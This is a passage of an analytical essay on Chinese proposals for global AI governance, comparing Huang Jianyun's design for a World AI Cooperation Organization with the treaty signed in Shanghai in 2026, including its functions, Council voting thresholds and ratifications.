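Xu replies by pointing to the history of the internet. Through long discussion, UN processes produced a definition of internet governance in 2005, a list of 18 policy issues and a lasting set of principles. The UN has no comparable definition of AI governance yet, and Xu expects one to take much more negotiation. Xu also argues that great powers need rules to avoid miscalculation, which gives them a reason to agree eventually. This reply explains why slow talks may be worth continuing, but it leaves open who should manage the risks in the meantime.

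Dai proposes a faster way to make AI rules in trade law. The World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, and Dai expects AI rules to make little progress that way. Under Dai's alternative, "consensus among like-minded members", willing states negotiate first and leave the agreement open for others to join. Dai's models are the WTO's joint statement initiative on electronic commerce and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, whose negotiations no great power dominated. Members could also accept different levels of commitment, depending on their technology and their ability to regulate.

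Dai wrote in April 2023, before the Initiative, and does not argue against UN leadership. But Dai's method conflicts with the second premise of the case for the UN, because states that could join later would be free to refuse, but they would not have helped write the text. Dai would base the AI rules on principles from the OECD, most of whose members are rich.

A small group of WTO members can start work on a new agreement without the others, but it also faces a legal obstacle, because adding the agreement to the WTO's own treaties requires the consensus of all members.

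The General Assembly has an advantage over the WTO in that it can adopt resolutions by vote. China's Initiative reduces this advantage by calling for consensus in AI governance.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

Jiang and Chen argue that an organization can follow democratic procedures and still produce soft law that lacks what they call substantive legitimacy. Soft law has this legitimacy when it is fair to those it affects and reflects real agreement among them.

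Jiang and Chen argue that the inequality begins before the vote, when expert groups and secretariats prepare drafts and states settle many points in informal talks. Developing countries have little part in this stage and often can only comment on texts that richer countries wrote. Once the organization adopts the text, its procedures make the outcome look more equal than it was. Jiang and Chen therefore want developing countries to help set the agenda from the beginning, and procedural rules that prevent abuse of discretion and treat members fairly.

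They also write that equal decision-making in plenary bodies reflects "substantive equality" (实质平等) between large and small states, which is not entirely consistent with their criticism. If equal votes were enough for substantive equality, much of that criticism would be unnecessary. The criticism is more convincing than the remark about voting.

Xu's history of the Compact supports this argument in that powerful states did reduce the role that developing countries wanted for the UN. But it also complicates the argument, because the developing countries' wording was there from the first draft. Early influence did not protect that wording, since bargaining power at the end of the negotiations also mattered.

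The same standard applies to resolution 78/311. Its many co-sponsors show wide support, but a state can co-sponsor a text it did not help write. Showing substantive legitimacy would require evidence of what the smaller co-sponsors asked for and whether China changed the draft in response.

Jiang and Chen expect China to help correct the imbalance because, as the largest developing country, it has the same character as most members of international organizations. This similarity is doubtful in AI, because China exports models and computing equipment while most developing countries buy them. Buyers may want lower prices or access to source code that Chinese sellers would rather not give. Jiang and Chen also cite the Initiative among soft-law proposals that China has made in international organizations, although China issued it alone.

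### From equal rights to computing power

The argument for capacity building starts from the Initiative's claim that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. A country without reliable electricity, chips or trained engineers can do little with that right. Yao therefore argues that AI will serve shared development only if countries can take part equally in governance and afford the technology. The conclusion is that countries with the means should help the others.

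In September 2024, China issued the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All to carry out resolution 78/311. The plan names sovereign equality as one of its principles and lists ten Chinese actions. In the Chinese text, eight of these are worded only as cooperation China is "willing" (愿) to undertake, in areas such as infrastructure, joint laboratories and datasets. Under the other two, the government "will" (将) provide training. One of those two sets a number and a deadline, with ten more seminars and workshops to be held by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. The firmest promises are therefore about training, which costs much less than computing power.

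Yao's own, more demanding standard is that cooperation should move from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building", which includes local computing infrastructure, models for languages with little training data, and tools for testing safety. Short-term training and equipment purchases are not enough, because they can leave a country dependent on its supplier. Malaysia, one of Yao's examples, shows how hard such dependence is to avoid. Yao presents the country as having a "sovereign" AI system, but a company central to the example uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia can keep and adapt the models, but it still has to buy the chips.

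Feng and Zhang identify four roles that international organizations can play: setting rules, providing platforms for negotiation, coordinating resources, and supervising. Capacity building falls mainly under coordinating resources. UNESCO has helped 25 African countries prepare education policies on digital technology and AI, and the UN Industrial Development Organization runs an alliance on AI in manufacturing that it founded with Huawei and others.

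Feng and Zhang are less persuasive on supervision. Their main example is an International Telecommunication Union resolution that calls for responsible and safe AI, but adopting principles does not ensure that anyone checks whether they are followed. They acknowledge in their conclusion that enforcement is weak. They also attribute the success of such projects to the neutrality of international organizations. A partnership with a company that sells the equipment casts doubt on that neutrality, especially since capacity building, as they note, creates long-term markets for exporters.

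Feng and Zhang come closest to describing help as a legal duty when they write that agencies such as UNESCO fulfil responsibilities under their charters. Those duties belong to the organizations, however, and do not oblige any state to pay. The official Chinese texts treat help as a policy goal.

Jiang and Chen suggest how a political goal could become a legal duty, although they do not apply the idea to AI. Trade preferences for developing countries began as a political principle in resolutions of the UN Conference on Trade and Development and later gained legal form in the world trading system. Law of the sea treaties also contain rules on capacity building and technology transfer, covering the deep seabed and marine life on the high seas.

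The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention could require seabed mining companies to make their technology available on commercial terms. Most industrial states stayed out of the convention until a 1994 agreement removed that obligation. A compulsory technology transfer clause in an AI treaty would probably meet the same resistance from both Chinese and American companies.

Jiang and Chen also mention China's support for UN work on the right to development. The Assembly's 1986 declaration on that right includes a duty of states to cooperate, but it is soft law, and the United States voted against it. A firmer basis for this duty would be the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty under which parties take steps through international assistance, "especially economic and technical". It also protects everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Neither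 Jiang and Chen nor Dai uses it for this purpose. The covenant sets no amount of aid and does not mention AI, so a state could use it to support a claim to cooperation, but hardly to claim a particular chip.

### Sovereignty and the rights of individuals

The stress on sovereignty can also weaken the protection of individual rights. In the Compact negotiations, some human rights language was deleted because developing countries objected to the fourth draft.

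Dai's partial reply is that American and European regulation rests on a Western idea of human rights that puts individual freedom first, and that Western governments increasingly use this idea to condemn certain social uses of AI. Dai wants the Chinese model to give more weight to collective and social interests. Governments can certainly apply human rights selectively. Jiang and Chen make that complaint about the Human Rights Council, which acted quickly on Ukraine and slowly on northern Ethiopia.

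But selective enforcement is a reason to enforce rights more evenly, not to protect individuals less. Neither article explains what someone could do if a government used AI to track or silence them in the name of a collective interest. Jiang and Chen accept that individuals have become subjects of international law in human rights, so even on their account sovereignty has limits.

The right to development could provide a better answer than either article does. Under the 1986 declaration it belongs to "every human person and all peoples", whereas the Chinese AI texts refer to the rights of countries. A government that asked for AI technology on this basis would be asking on behalf of its people, and using the technology to suppress them would contradict its own claim.

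## The World AI Cooperation Organization: scholars' designs and the treaty that was signed

The Initiative, the Action Plan and resolution 78/311 do not oblige any state to share AI technology or to test a model before release. Huang Jianyun, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, wants a treaty organization that could impose such duties, and sets out a full design for it in a post on Völkerrechtsblog.

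Huang starts with the fact that a model trained in Silicon Valley can reach users in Nairobi within seconds. If each state regulates alone, developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, multinational companies face conflicting demands, and some harms are no regulator's responsibility. Huang calls this both a collective-action problem and a "global commons problem". The first description is better, because a state that regulates strictly on its own may lose business to states that do not. The second is not quite right, because a commons is a resource such as a high-seas fishery, which no state controls and everyone can deplete, while data centres stand on some state's territory and companies own the models.

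### Huang's four models

For the intergovernmental model, Huang looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, verify designs and take environmental samples. Huang sees two weaknesses: the agency's Statute took many years to conclude, and members with different interests often deadlock. Huang would therefore begin with a framework treaty and add stricter protocols as agreement grows.

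The IAEA's powers also depend on other treaties, which Huang does not discuss. For most states, the duty to open all their nuclear material to inspection comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and a separate safeguards agreement, not from joining the agency itself. IAEA inspectors also have physical material to count, whereas an AI inspector could visit a data centre but could not easily tell how many copies of a model exist elsewhere.

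The expert model comes from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. A state that departs from its standards must notify the organization of the difference, and Huang credits this modest rule with creating a habit of compliance. Huang borrows the idea of standing committees of AI safety specialists from this model, and a binding treaty would give their standards force. However, aviation standards are easier to enforce because an airline from a country with poor safety oversight can lose access to foreign airports, whereas a chatbot can reach users abroad without physical access to their country.

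The third model is the non-governmental organization. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Huang writes that the letter shaped the agenda of Britain's AI summit but produced no regulation. Huang would give such groups a formal role through an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and governments have an equal voice.

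Huang bases this council on the International Labour Organization (ILO), where each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, so governments hold half the votes. The post incorrectly gives governments, employers and workers one vote each. ILO delegates also vote on labour treaties, whereas Huang's council could only advise.

The last model is the joint scientific project. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a council of states sets the budget and a scientific committee evaluates experiments. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules, and the partners waive damage claims against each other. Huang borrows this approach for two subsidiary bodies, a Compute Resource Consortium and a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility. Each would have its own protocol and voting rules but answer to WAICO's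 governing council.

### The organization that Huang wants

Huang combines these parts in an intergovernmental body limited to civilian AI. It would set binding standards for high-risk uses, including safety tests and checks that a product meets the rules, and would monitor compliance and help settle disputes. Advanced member states would pay into a Technology Transfer Fund, and members would run a shared pool of computing power. Developers of high-risk systems built with public money would have to accept technology-sharing terms to get a licence.

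This is much closer to a legal right to assistance than anything in the official Chinese texts. It also places the heaviest costs on the states that can most easily stay out. Because Huang wants sovereign equality in the plenary, a country that paid for much of the fund would have the same vote as one that only received money from it. That would give the Global South real influence, but it would give the United States, and perhaps China, a reason not to join. Huang does not resolve this problem or explain what would happen to a member that broke a binding standard.

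### What the states signed

The treaty that 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 is far less ambitious. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has reviewed its main articles.

Under Article 2, WAICO's purposes are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address its risks together. Only Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. Many systems have both civilian and military uses (a model that maps floods from satellite images can also find vehicles), so members may disagree about what counts as civilian.

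Article 3 also lists WAICO's functions. The organization is to match suppliers of AI with buyers among its members, support capacity building, encourage joint research and open-source development, and cooperate with other international organizations. In Magliveras's paraphrase, it is also to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is to promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process as well. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists "harmonizing" technical standards as a main function. "Harmonizing" is a stronger word, since states can coordinate their standards without adopting the same ones.

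None of these functions resembles inspection or enforcement. Soon after the signing, the state broadcaster CCTV reported, citing unnamed official sources, that membership would not bring "unnecessary constraints" (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with outsiders. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but the report was clearly meant to reassure governments. Huang, by contrast, considers constraints on dangerous AI a main reason to have the organization.

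WAICO's only two principal organs are a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras finds no details of the chairperson's powers.

Article 9 allows WAICO to raise money from many sources. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. Other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals may contribute too, but the Council must approve their contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from its projects. The limits on outside contributions will matter if a company that sells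 AI through the matching platform also offers to fund the platform.

Membership is open to all states, with no listed criteria, but the Council must approve applications. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but still owes any contributions that fell due before it left.

| | Huang's proposal | The WAICO Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |
| Standards | Binding for high-risk uses | Coordination of rules and standards |
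| Compliance | Monitoring and dispute settlement | No monitoring function |
| Technology transfer | Fund paid for by advanced members | Cooperation, training and matching of suppliers with buyers |
| Computing | Shared pool | No shared pool among the functions |
| Experts and civil society | Standing committees and an advisory council | No principal organ for either |

Some of these differences could shrink without a new treaty, because the Council has the power to establish subsidiary bodies. It could create an expert committee or a voluntary computing fund next year if members agreed to pay. Compulsory inspections would be much harder to introduce, since a subsidiary body cannot normally have powers that its parent organization lacks.

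### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members "present and voting".

With *N* members, the quorum is 2*N*/3, rounded up. If *V* members vote for or against, a decision needs 2*V*/3 votes in favour, also rounded up. The table shows both thresholds for the original 29 signatories, the 38 that China's foreign ministry counted in November 2026, and the three ratifications that bring the treaty into force.

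| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and a single vote for three. Thirteen votes out of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two-thirds, and one vote out of two is only half. Both figures can be right if a member abstains and WAICO follows the practice of the UN General Assembly, where "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against. One abstention among 20 members then leaves 19 votes, of which 13 are enough. If two members are present and one abstains, the other can decide alone. But a single member could never override another that voted against it, so the danger is smaller than Magliveras suggests.

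Abstentions also matter in a larger Council. If 26 of 38 members attended and 14 abstained, eight votes could carry a decision against four. This would be a real risk on technical subjects, where small delegations may have no instructions from their governments.

The fallback vote also departs from the Initiative, which called for decisions by consensus. Under the Agreement, China has one vote and no veto, so if all 38 members voted, it would need 12 others to block a proposal. This voting rule is probably the most valuable part of the treaty for smaller members, although a country that pays much of the budget has other ways to influence members.

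### Signatures and ratifications

The first 29 signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. Ten of the 29 were African and twelve were Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. CCTV reported that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July. The United States has not signed.

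Georgia had already signed the European AI Convention in September 2024, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. A government can therefore support both treaties. They hardly overlap, since the European convention is about protecting individuals, while the World AI Cooperation Organization treaty is mainly about cooperation between states.

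The Chinese government calls all signatories founding members, but Magliveras says only those that have ratified count as members for the quorum. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026, in a decision that Beijing Daily published. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first state to ratify, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

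Russia followed within two weeks. A government resolution published on 18 November accepted the Agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the resolution, according to the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti. In treaty law, acceptance usually binds a state as ratification does. If Russia's acceptance counts towards the three ratifications Article 15 requires, the Agreement needs only one more.

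Russia's acceptance of the treaty by government resolution suggests that Moscow does not expect WAICO's decisions on AI policy to be binding. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on joining an international organization if the organization's decisions would legally bind Russia.

WAICO could soon begin work with only China, Russia and one other member. Any two of them would form a quorum and could outvote the third. Magliveras worries that this would turn the organization into a bilateral arrangement. A more lasting problem is that these three could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before the other 35 signatories had a vote. Later members could presumably change those rules, but only with a two-thirds majority. Jiang and Chen's complaint that developing countries often arrive after others have written the text would then apply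 to a body founded in those countries' name. China could avoid this by postponing the main rules until more signatories have ratified.

### Does WAICO complement the UN or compete with it?

The Initiative supported UN discussions on an AI institution but left open whether the institution would be a UN body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", and Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out.

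Founding WAICO outside the UN breaks no rule of international law, since states are free to do so. WAICO's independence is also consistent with the Initiative's wording, but the way it was founded is harder to reconcile with China's own policy. The General Assembly debated the plan for the IAEA, which is also independent, and states approved its Statute at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956. WAICO's founders instead signed its treaty in Shanghai at China's invitation.

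A defender of China's policy could reply that WAICO is not the institution proposed in the Initiative. CCTV's official sources call it a platform for exchange and cooperation, which would leave the UN free to create a stronger body later. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative at the World AI Conference the day after the signing, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

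The argument that WAICO complements the UN is mainly that the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal with evidence and debate, while WAICO could train officials and arrange projects. Article 3 calls for convergence with the UN process, and official sources quoted by CCTV promise that WAICO will support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. Guterres's attendance at the signing gives the argument some diplomatic support, but UN approval would have to come from the member states.

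Guterres's speech also contains a good argument for the other side. He said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's membership. Others may apply, but the Council decides whether to admit them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, described a larger ambition for WAICO than training officials. Xinhua reported that he told the same conference it could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI worldwide.

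WAICO and the UN are most likely to compete over rules and standards. The Action Plan left technical standards to bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, but Article 3 gives WAICO a role in aligning them. Suppose Laos wants to buy a Chinese medical model. WAICO would support the wider system if it helped both countries apply an existing international test, but its members would create a rival system if they developed their own test and recognised only each other's results. "Convergence" with the UN could describe either course, because members might follow UN positions or agree on their own first and then promote them at the UN.

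Magliveras expects WAICO to gain influence because the UN is making so little progress towards binding rules. Magliveras asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue, or ignore its work when drafting a legal instrument, if WAICO had produced binding principles. But WAICO's listed functions do not clearly give it the power to produce them. Coordinating members' rules is different from legislating for them, and a two-thirds vote on a budget does not imply a power to impose safety law. The UN panel has no mandate to draft treaties either. Magliveras also writes that the European AI Convention has no ratifications, which is out of date because the EU ratified it in May.

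Influence without binding power is more plausible. Magliveras cites a suggestion by A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that China will use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions. If thirty-eight states prepared common positions in Shanghai, they would be a substantial group at the Global Dialogue. Regional groups and the Group of 77 already coordinate in this way, so the practice is not improper. But WAICO would add a permanent secretariat in China, which proposed the organization, and small foreign ministries with few AI specialists might come to rely on the secretariat's drafts.

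The treaty's wording better supports the complementary reading for now, mainly because WAICO has so little power to displace other organizations. A formal agreement with the UN would strengthen that reading. The IAEA has had one since 1957 and reports to the General Assembly every year. The Agreement allows WAICO to cooperate with other organizations. CCTV's sources say that WAICO's members will explore cooperation with the UN, but they don't mention a duty to report to it.
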